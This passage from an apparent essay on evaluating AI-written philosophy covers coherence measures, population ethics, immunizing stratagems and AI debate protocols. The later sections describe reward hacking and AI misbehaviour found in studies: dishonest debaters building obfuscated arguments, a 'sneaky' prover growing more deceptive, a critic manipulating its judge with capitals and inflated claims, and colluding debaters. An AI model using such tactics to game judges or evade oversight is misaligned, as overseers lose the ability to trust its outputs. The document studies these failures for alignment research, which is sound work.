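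Shogenji gives the example, which Olsson discusses, of a person who believes only a few very unspecific things, such as that some animals sleep sometimes. These beliefs are very likely all true, though they have little to do with each other. Medical science as a whole is highly coherent but almost certainly contains errors. It is still far more useful than those few beliefs, so a proxy that favoured the cautious believer would be a poor guide to progress.

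### The mere addition paradox

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit introduced its best-known puzzle, the mere addition paradox. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) uses a variant with three possible worlds. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living.

| World | Inhabitants | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
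| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Four claims about these worlds look plausible:

- *Addition*: A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
- *Equality*: Z is better than A+, because the same people have a higher total, a higher average and equal shares.
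- *Transitivity*: if one world is better than another, and that world is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- *Anti-repugnance*: A is better than Z, because a million wonderful lives are better than any number of lives that are barely worth living.

The four claims cannot all be true, because addition, equality and transitivity together imply that Z is better than A. Parfit gave the name *repugnant conclusion* to the general form of this result, that for any world full of happy people, a large enough world of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In his original version the extra people don't affect the others, so the first step is only that A+ is not worse than A. Rocché sets out that version as four similar, jointly inconsistent claims in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*.

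Hedging removes the contradiction quickly. An author can write that adding happy people usually improves a world, that equality tends to be good, that "better than" is normally transitive, and that A is arguably better than Z. These statements are consistent and conflict with nobody's intuitions, but they no longer imply anything about how A, A+ and Z compare, because any of the three comparisons could be an exception.

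Qualifying a principle is a legitimate way to reach coherence if the qualification specifies the exceptions. Critical-level theories, for example, hold that an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold, such as 10. The people at level 1 in A+ then don't count in its favour, and the argument for Z fails. But this theory is precise enough to have counterexamples. On the version that Huemer discusses, lives below the threshold make the world worse, so a large enough population with lives barely worth living is worse than a world full of tormented people. The vague "usually" has no such consequence, so a judge who counts counterexamples will prefer it to the precise theory.

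A more extreme way to reach coherence is to adopt a principle with no content. "One world is better than another exactly when the balance of morally relevant considerations favours it" sounds like a principle, but both Huemer and his opponents could accept it, because it fits the judgment that A is better than Z and the opposite judgment equally well.

Huemer keeps addition, equality and transitivity, and accepts that Z is better than A. His theory therefore conflicts with an intuition that most philosophers share, but it gains content. He defends the *total utility principle*, on which a world with more total well-being is always better in that respect, so the theory ranks every pair of worlds.

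People who keep anti-repugnance have to accept some other counterintuitive claim. If average well-being is what matters, A is better than A+ and the paradox disappears. But suppose someone must add either one miserable person at level −10 or a million mildly happy people at level 1 to world A. The happy people would cut the average from 100 to 50.5, whereas the miserable person would barely change it, so the average view favours creating the miserable person. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give up transitivity instead. Parfit preferred a view on which losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if it brings great benefits to other people. Huemer objects that hearing Mozart could then matter more than food and medical care for millions. Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, concludes that every theory of population choice has seriously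 counterintuitive implications. Since many of these theories are consistent, we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

### Scoring the ways out

A toy calculation shows what a system would do if it optimized different coherence measures. Suppose that exactly one of the four claims is false, with a 50% chance that it is anti-repugnance, 30% that it is addition, and 10% each for equality and transitivity. Suppose also that each hedged claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. Rejecting a claim means asserting that it is false and keeping the other three.

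| Position | Chance that all of it is true | Overlap measure | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four hedged claims | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Four tautologies | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reject anti-repugnance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reject addition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Reject transitivity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Assert anti-repugnance four times in different words | 0.5 | 1 | 8.0 |

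A system could maximize its probability of being right, or its score on the overlap measure, by writing tautologies. Shogenji's measure doesn't reward tautologies, but it does reward biting bullets, and it gives the highest score for biting the least plausible one. Rejecting transitivity is the right answer in only 10% of cases, yet it scores higher than rejecting anti-repugnance. This happens because the formula divides by the probabilities of the individual claims, so it favours agreement on something improbable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson has suggested that the measure captures how striking an agreement is rather than how complete it is.

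Repetition scores even better. A claim with a probability of one half, stated four times, scores 1/0.5³ = 8, and with more repetitions the score grows without limit. Shogenji's reply is to count beliefs by their sources rather than their contents. That works for witnesses, but an essay usually has one author, who wrote each part to fit the others.

The encyclopedia describes a proof by Olsson that shows why coherence needs good sources. Suppose several reports of the same claim are independent, meaning that only the claim's truth or falsity links them. If no single report makes the claim more probable, all of them together don't either. Coherence can therefore strengthen existing credibility but can't create it. A language model that revises its answers until they fit together also destroys the independence that would have made their agreement impressive.

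Even with independent and credible sources, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this with two sets of claims, one of which is more probable if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. A measure based only on the claims must therefore rank the two sets wrongly at some level of reliability. Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence raises the probability of truth. He may be right, since the theorem rules out only a general rule that the more coherent of two sets is the more probable one.

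### When giving up an intuition is justified

Bullet-biting may be exactly what progress requires, because the abandoned intuition may be false. Huemer offers five considerations that count in favour of revising an intuition:

- it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions
- a plausible theory explains how people could have come to have it by mistake
- several independent arguments count against it
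- it is a "bare" intuition, with little support from other intuitions and no good theoretical explanation
- a natural theory explains why the opposite would be true

He thinks anti-repugnance meets all five. To explain the mistake, he suggests four possible biases. People may imagine living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more, which ignores how many others get to live. They can't picture the difference between a million people and a hundred million. They underestimate what small amounts add up to. And they may confuse a life that is slightly good with one that is slightly bad.

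The case for bias is strongest where people make the same error on questions with known answers. Huemer asks readers to imagine folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times. He expects most people to guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but the answer is about 18 million miles. If people misjudge such quantities when nothing moral is at stake, that is some reason to distrust their view of Z, whether or not one wants Huemer's conclusion.

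Some of his other criteria give less protection against motivated revision. A person who only wanted coherence would drop an intuition anyway if it conflicted with others, had no theory behind it and had a neat theory against it. The confusion between slightly good and slightly bad lives weakens the objection to Huemer's conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion harder to understand. In *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, Cowie argues that nobody has a sufficiently clear sense of what a minimally good life is like, so many claims on both sides are poorly founded.

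To justify rejecting an intuition, an author should give a reason to distrust it that would hold even if it conflicted with no theory. The author should also examine the intuitions that support the theory as critically as those that oppose it. Huemer does some of this for transitivity by arguing that someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could be led to pay for a series of trades and end up with what they started with, but less money.

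The revised theory should also apply to new cases, and its author should accept the results. On the total utility principle, a world with a million people in torment at −100 and 300 million at level 1 has a total of 200 million, so it is better than A. Someone who accepts Z because the argument is sound has to accept this too or find a premise to reject, while someone who only wanted to remove a contradiction will be tempted to add an exception.

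These tests are harder to apply to AI-written philosophy, because a language model can produce a fluent debunking explanation of any intuition that conflicts with its conclusion. One check would be to ask the model to debunk each of the four claims. If a *held-out judge*, one that played no part in training or selection, finds all four explanations equally convincing, the explanations give no reason to drop one claim rather than another.

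### Selecting labels for coherence

Optimizing for coherence can work remarkably well when the system already has the right concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that labels data without human answers. Given a few thousand claims, for example, the model must mark each one true or false. ICM searches for the labels that maximize

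score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. The inconsistencies are violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels.

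On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models trained this way were 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, they were 77.0% accurate, compared with 78.1%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, which suggests that ICM's labels agree better with how the model understands the task.

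Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They counted any poem that mentions the sun as better than one that doesn't, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Optimizing for coherence can bring out a concept that is already salient in the model, but can't add a standard the model lacks. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a related theoretical result, that coherence-based self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's prior approximates the data-generating process well.

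It is unclear which concept of quality a model would find in philosophy. If it learned from its training text that good philosophy is whatever famous departments produce, ICM could generate very consistent labels that track academic prestige.

The second failure was vacuity, in which every claim gets the same label, so each label is easy to predict from the others. On the helpfulness task, the search almost always ended this way when the researchers removed the consistency rule, which forbids labeling two answers as each better than the other. On TruthfulQA, this collapse was rare even without a rule. Philosophical prose is harder to protect, because a writer can say that both sides have a point without breaking any logical rule.

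### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

ICM uses a fixed model to decide which labels are coherent. Other methods change the model while it is being scored for consistency, which allows a more direct shortcut. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) observes that, even without training, a model becomes almost perfectly consistent if it always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling. Its answers then agree because they are nearly identical, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are correct.

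In majority-vote training, a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealized assumptions, this drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that, on competition mathematics, agreement among the model's answers rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with the true answers, but accuracy did not benefit.

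*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from science problems. After 846 training steps, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the final answer 0 regardless of the problem. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. The model evidently could still do the chemistry, but the reward did not depend on whether it reported the result.

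A bonus for exploring different answers may help keep a model from collapsing into uniform ones. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answering 64 multiple-choice questions settled on the same letter for most of them. In some settings, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse in a varied model was too small to restore variety in one that had already collapsed. So it is better to watch for uniform answers early than to try to fix them later.

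Moral questions are closer to philosophy because they have no agreed answer key. Before models are trained for consistency, it carries some information about their answers to these questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to change their verdict on an altered scenario if their verdicts on the original had varied, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 across four models. This shows that inconsistency is a sign of a fragile verdict, but not that a stable verdict is correct.

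*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether rewarding good moral arguments leads to better moral judgment. The Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and, to rule out easy compromises, used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. For each dilemma and perspective, it wrote eight arguments, judged all 28 pairs in both orders, and was rewarded for the arguments that won. Before this training, the model's judgments of human-written arguments matched human preferences in 78.5% of the pairs it could decide.

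They then tested the model on moral questions it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

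The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgment didn't improve. It still tended to agree with whoever told the story, and its accuracy on fables fell slightly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premise, the one in the user's question. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

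The experiment shows that the share of verdicts that depend on the order of the options can fall by half without any gain in judgment. The improvement in consistency also didn't carry over to other tasks. When the trained model judged pairs of human arguments, changing their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. The reward was for argument quality, not consistency, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains directly on order-consistency. The study used one small model and trained it once in each configuration, though two variants of the training produced much the same pattern.

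### Does preference training favour hedging?

Hedging nearly disappeared in that experiment, so optimization doesn't always push a model towards caution. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences generally rewards confidence, because raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate but hedged one. The argument is based on earlier work, not a new measurement.

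The direction can also reverse with different training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answers happened to be longer and more hedged. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Sometimes the preference for hedging is deliberate. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide for conversations that awards up to four points for phrases such as "it depends". That makes sense if the aim is to keep a disagreement friendly, but it would be a mistake to train a philosopher with the same guide, because an author can earn the points without having any particular doubt.

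A hedge is useful when it marks a claim that readers should trust less. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested this on questions with known answers. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging carried some information. But most wrong answers had no hedge, and the models' wording was a poor guide to correctness overall. Given one wrong and one right answer, a reader who picked the more hedged one as wrong would be correct only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Penalizing all hedges would remove this weak signal along with the uninformative hedges.

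A more promising test changes the evidence and checks whether the conclusion changes too. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) includes such a score to catch models that defer to a user's opinion. In its example, a user favours a universal basic income, and the model gets evidence for the policy in one case and against it in the other. If it gives nearly the same hedged endorsement both times, the score is close to zero. The same method could expose some vacuous philosophy. An editor could replace an essay's main premise with its negation and ask the author, human or AI, to revise the rest. If the conclusion can stay the same, either the argument didn't need the premise or the conclusion has too little content for the premise to affect it.

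## Survival of objections and arguments built to avoid refutation

Hedging makes a thesis more coherent and gives critics less to attack. An author who doesn't want to hedge can use an *immunizing stratagem*, a move that protects a claim from objections without answering them. Surviving objections is evidence for a claim only if critics would probably have shown it was false if it were, and immunizing stratagems make that less likely.

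### From Popper to Boudry

In a book first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. He saw that a defender can rescue any theory by changing a definition, adding an assumption or questioning the observer's competence. He later called this "immunizing" a theory, a term he credited to the German philosopher Hans Albert. In a passage that Ondráček (2021) quotes in lecture slides, Popper concludes that "we must exclude at least some immunizations". He still accepted additions that left the theory at least as easy to test as before.

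Imre Lakatos was more accepting of such adjustments. On his account, every research programme has a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which scientists revise first when something goes wrong. Good scientists therefore protect their theories too, and what matters is how they do it.

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, widened the subject to belief systems in general, in a chapter that draws on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman. He distinguishes *immunizing strategies*, which defenders bring in from outside, from *epistemic defense mechanisms*, which are part of the belief system's structure. Astrology does not require vague predictions, so an astrologer who words a horoscope to fit almost any outcome is using an immunizing strategy. Freud held that people reject psychoanalysis because they repress the wishes it describes. If his theory of the mind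 were right, one would expect such resistance, so this is an epistemic defense mechanism.

Boudry admits that strategies and defense mechanisms are often hard to tell apart. The difference still matters to an editor, who can cut a strategy from an essay but can't remove a defense mechanism without changing the theory.

### Five stratagems

Psychological egoism is the view that people only ever act in their own interest. An obvious objection is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist can answer this objection in at least five ways without learning anything from it.

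One way to protect a theory from refutation is to add an ad hoc exception. An egoist might say that people always act in their own interest, except in combat. This deals with the soldier, but nothing in egoism explains why combat should be different, and the egoist can add another exception when someone raises kidney donors as a counterexample.

Another way to avoid refutation is to redefine a term. Lakatos called one form of this *monster-barring*, in a dialogue about the rule that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. The rule holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). One of Lakatos's characters rejects such counterexamples as monsters that were never real polyhedra. The egoist can similarly say that the soldier's leap was a reflex and not really an action.

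The egoist can also retreat from the claim that people care only about their own welfare to the weaker claim that people act on their own desires. The weaker claim is nearly trivial and fits the soldier, who desired to save his comrades. When the critic has gone, the egoist returns to the stronger claim. Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey doctrine", after castles where people wanted to live on the open land, the bailey, but could defend only the stone tower, the motte. Boudry finds the same pattern in Freud, who insisted that repressed sexual desire causes all neuroses but broadened "libido" to include a general self-love when he had to explain the neuroses of soldiers after the First World War.

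Critics can also make this accusation too easily. In a 2015 exchange about religion, Clark objected to treating God as a scientific hypothesis, because faith is more like believing that other people have minds. Boudry (2015), in *The Relentless Retreat*, replied that this objection equivocates on the word "hypothesis". But someone who has only defended the modest claim isn't retreating, so the accusation needs evidence that the same person also makes the bolder one.

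The egoist may instead explain away critics by saying that people deny egoism because they like to think well of themselves. Boudry notes that some defenders of Marxism similarly dismiss outside criticism as "bourgeois class consciousness". The egoist may be right about the critics' motives, but that doesn't show that the soldier acted in his own interest.

Finally, the egoist can publish forty arguments. A critic who spends a month refuting five of them still has thirty-five left. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about this in AI safety research, where AI agents can produce work faster than people can check it and hurried reviewers miss more mistakes. They add that many papers may rest on the same doubtful assumption without readers noticing. In philosophy, ten arguments that free will is an illusion may all assume that earlier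 events determine every later one.

### Refinement or evasion

Good philosophers sometimes revise a thesis in response to objections, but a good revision superficially looks much like an ad hoc exception. Lakatos proposed a way to tell them apart. A change to a theory is *progressive* if the new version predicts something the old one didn't, and better still if the prediction comes true. It is *degenerating* if it only accommodates the problem that prompted it.

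When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. The proposal told them where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were legitimate because each could have failed.

Philosophical theories imply verdicts on new cases, though they rarely predict observations. Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and so believes, correctly, that it is three o'clock. Her belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers deny that she knows the time. One repair adds that the belief must not depend on a false assumption, such as that the clock is working. This explains the clock case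 and also implies verdicts on cases its inventors had not considered. In one that critics soon found, a driver in a region full of fake barns happens to look at the only real one. He seems to assume nothing false, but many philosophers doubt that he knows it is a barn. The repair may be wrong, but it was progress because people learned something from testing it, whereas they would have learned nothing from a repair that only made an exception for cases like the clock.

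Some replies are harder to classify. Critics of the argument that living things show intelligent design point to badly designed organs. Michael Behe, who defends the argument, answers that nobody can know a designer's reasons. Boudry reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober considered this a good reply, since critics have no more right than defenders to assume what a designer would want. Boudry himself regards it as a retreat typical of a degenerating programme. He would let defenders add assumptions about the designer's aims, as long as these are elegant and unify many observations instead of being tailored to each one.

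Sober has a point about the critics' assumptions, but Behe's reply also weakens the case for design. If nobody can say what a designer would do, well-designed organs are no more evidence for design than badly designed ones are evidence against it. One way to test a suspicious reply is to check whether it would also remove the evidence for the claim it defends.

Lakatos applied his distinction to series of theories developed over years. A judge who sees only one essay has a much harder task, because they don't know whether its author will accept the next counterexample or add another exception.

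### Why selection favours them

Suppose each checkable claim in an essay has a 90% chance of surviving scrutiny, independently of the others. An essay with ten such claims then has about a 35% chance of surviving intact (0.9¹⁰), and an essay with two has an 81% chance (0.9²). The essay with two claims looks more than twice as reliable, although each of its claims is no more likely to survive.

Repeated selection compounds the difference. A model might start by making ten commitments in half of its essays and two in the other half. If a developer keeps the essays that survive and trains the model to write the two kinds in the same proportions as the survivors, the share of two-commitment essays rises to 70% after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three.

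The developer could score an essay by multiplying its chance of survival by its number of commitments. With these figures, an essay with nine or ten commitments would score best. But a model could then pad its essays with commitments nobody would dispute, so the developer would also need a judge who can tell a substantial commitment from a trivial one.

A commitment fails when it is false and a critic shows that it is, so besides saying less, an author can improve its chances of surviving by being right more often or by making errors harder to find. The table below compares these two methods, assuming that critics never refute a true commitment.

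| Author | Commitments that are false | False ones that critics expose | Chance that all ten survive | Survivors that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 50% | 35% | 11% |
| More accurate | 2% | 50% | 90% | 1% |
| Harder to check | 20% | 5% | 90% | 19% |

The second and third authors have the same survival rate, so an optimizer rewarded only for survival will move towards whichever of their methods is easier to learn. Moving an ambiguous phrase takes less skill than solving a philosophical problem. If Lyu and colleagues' exposure rule carries over from mathematics, the first stratagems to spread will be those the model already uses often and the judge often accepts.

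Boudry partly attributes the lasting appeal of belief systems such as astrology to immunizing strategies and defense mechanisms. Doctrines that deflect criticism stay in circulation, whether or not anyone designed them to deflect it. Training a model on a judge's verdicts could select for philosophical positions in the same way, but in days instead of centuries.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by *debate*. Two AIs argue before a judge, and the winner earns a reward. The judge may be unable to assess a long argument as a whole, but the debaters can narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can assess. They hoped that an honest debater would usually win, because a false position must have a weak step somewhere and the opponent can point to it.

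*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes people playing this game with physics questions. Dishonest debaters were evasive, making ambiguous statements early on and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient, much as in a motte and bailey. Barnes and Christiano's remedy, for AI debaters, is to save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer.

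They had no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the fatal error is.

In their logical example, someone wants to defend a false conclusion, F, with an argument that is hard to refute. The person chooses a claim, A, that seems 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In elementary logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one of the assertions is false, but nobody knows which because nobody knows whether A is true.

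The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with further uncertain claims. This gives four assertions, one of them false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. A critic who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

The ordinary-language version is less tidy but harder to spot. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat the process for each new claim. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have many substantial falsehoods to build on. Barnes and Christiano were able to construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

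A judge who distrusts long arguments with many essential steps will also distrust honest arguments, which often have that form. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written about 30 steps and were less than half done. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would say of an obfuscated argument. The judge will find that every step they check in the honest argument is correct, as is nearly every step in the obfuscated one.

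Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than those where they could soon write an argument that a layperson can check. Experienced philosophers are in this position when an argument strikes them as a trick before they can name the false premise. A judge who requires critics to locate the error will ignore this suspicion, but accepting suspicion alone would let critics dismiss any argument.

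One commenter doubted that obfuscation explains most bad arguments. The commenter wrote that people who disagree about God or politics hold whole sets of beliefs and use each belief to explain away problems with another. An atheist may ask who made God, and a believer answers that God is eternal and perfectly simple, so needs no maker. Another commenter replied that the believer could say the same about the atheist. This kind of disagreement is probably closer to most philosophical disputes than the example of the 1,024 assertions is. Both sides know exactly which step they disagree about, so narrowing the debate to that step doesn't help the judge.

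### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

According to a summary on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater can with little effort produce an argument that an honest opponent can refute only with an impractical amount of computation. *Prover–estimator debate*, a protocol from 2025, is meant to spare the opponent that computation.

One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is, without having to identify which is false. The prover then picks a sub-claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process continues until it reaches something the judge can assess directly. An honest estimator could give each of the 1,024 assertions a probability of 1,023/1,024. These estimates are accurate, and they allow for one false assertion, which is enough to undermine the conclusion.

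The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which is that for any true claim, the honest prover has an argument whose conclusion doesn't become much more or less probable when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Long arguments can fail this condition even when they are sound. If an argument needs 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are true is about 90% when each has a probability of 99.9%, but about 37% when each has a probability of 99%. No judge can reliably tell a philosophical premise that is 99% likely from one that is 99.9% likely, so honest philosophers would have to rely on short arguments, or on several lines of support that don't all fail together.

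The last stage may also be less reliable in philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume a person can judge each of the smallest sub-claims clearly and correctly, but on hard questions experts will still disagree about some of them. For example, an argument about ethics may depend on whether it is wrong to push one man off a bridge to save five, and many philosophers disagree about that. Debate would still help if the sub-claims were easier to judge than the original question, but nobody has shown that they usually are.

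There is some evidence that the theory doesn't transfer easily to practice, even when answers can be checked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of the prover–estimator protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, and tested it on long reading tasks with verifiable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

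### What debate does for a judge

The best-known positive result comes from reading comprehension. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small follow-up with GPT-4 Turbo, used a similar set-up and included *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

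Only instructions and selection among several possible replies made those debaters persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instead trained models to win. It was the first to report a significant gain in judges' accuracy from such training, again in reading comprehension, after earlier attempts had found none. According to the paper, debate will keep working only if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

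The benefit of debate also depends on the judge's ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested more recent models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairings included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash.

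All of these tasks have answers that the experimenters could look up. In Khan's experiment, debaters could also quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so a debater with the wrong answer had to argue against the text. A debate about whether numbers exist has no such text, so these results may be weak evidence of how well a judge would do in one.

### Training a critic as well

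If a fixed judge is easy to exploit, a natural remedy is to train a critic alongside the arguer and reward the critic for learning to expose each new trick.

In an early experiment with a related idea, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024 trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small verifier to tell them apart. The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky model's, which had become more deceptive through competition with the verifier.

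*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the clearest recent result, from an experiment in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model, Alice, solved competition mathematics problems, and another, Bob, criticized the solutions. An AI judge read the exchange and decided whether Alice was right. When Alice trained without Bob, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, Alice's accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training with the correct answers.

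Bob pointed out real mistakes, but he also learned to manipulate the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of his visible output. A sample prompt in the underlying paper, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), allows 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such a limit may also keep out substantive criticisms. This problem would be worse in philosophy, where a good objection often needs an example and a reply to the obvious defence.

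They worry less about Bob's honesty than one might expect. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and after training they keep only Alice's first answer. An overly harsh critic does little harm if Alice can still get more reward by being right, as she apparently could in mathematics. In philosophy, a critic can call almost any argument question-begging or incomplete, and if that works equally well against good and bad arguments, Alice gets no useful signal from it. Judges do fall for weak objections. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave very high marks to a philosophical objection that Cooper and colleagues' expert raters had scored at or near zero.

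It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributes. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 argue before weaker judges on 28 questions, using best-of-*n* selection as a less compute-intensive substitute for training. When the researchers selected answers by the judge's verdict alone, the arguer won more often but accuracy fell on programming problems and formal proofs. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the drop in accuracy on programming and proofs, but selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference.

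The group calls this last result inconclusive, because its method can't detect small effects and the questions may have been too easy. The researchers had also turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money, and they noticed that, as a result, it often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding the real one. By then the judge had stopped accepting its claims, a problem that human referees will recognize.

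An honest critic can push an arguer towards obscurity even while improving. Suppose that 20% of a model's clear essays and 50% of its obscure ones contain a serious flaw. An untrained critic exposes the flaw in 30% of the flawed clear essays and 10% of the flawed obscure ones, so 94% of clear essays and 95% of obscure essays pass. Training raises those exposure rates to 90% and 20%, so 82% of clear essays and 90% of obscure essays now pass. The critic has improved on both kinds of essay, but the advantage of obscure essays has grown from one percentage point to eight. Clear essays would pass more often only if the trained critic exposed more than 36% of the flawed obscure ones.

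These numbers are invented, and no experiment has yet measured the real values for philosophy. But the pattern follows whenever a critic improves mainly on arguments whose flaws it can locate. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that when AI systems are trained on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, which colluding AIs would not do.

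The judge could break the pattern by failing any essay whose argument the critic can't follow. This would reward clear writing, but it would also fail correct arguments that are too difficult for the critic to follow, and reward the critic for pretending not to understand.

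## Approval by human experts

A critic can only advise, so someone still has to judge the work, and philosophers trust other philosophers most to do that. A system that learns from philosophers' judgments learns both what they value and which mistakes they miss.

### The errors that survive review

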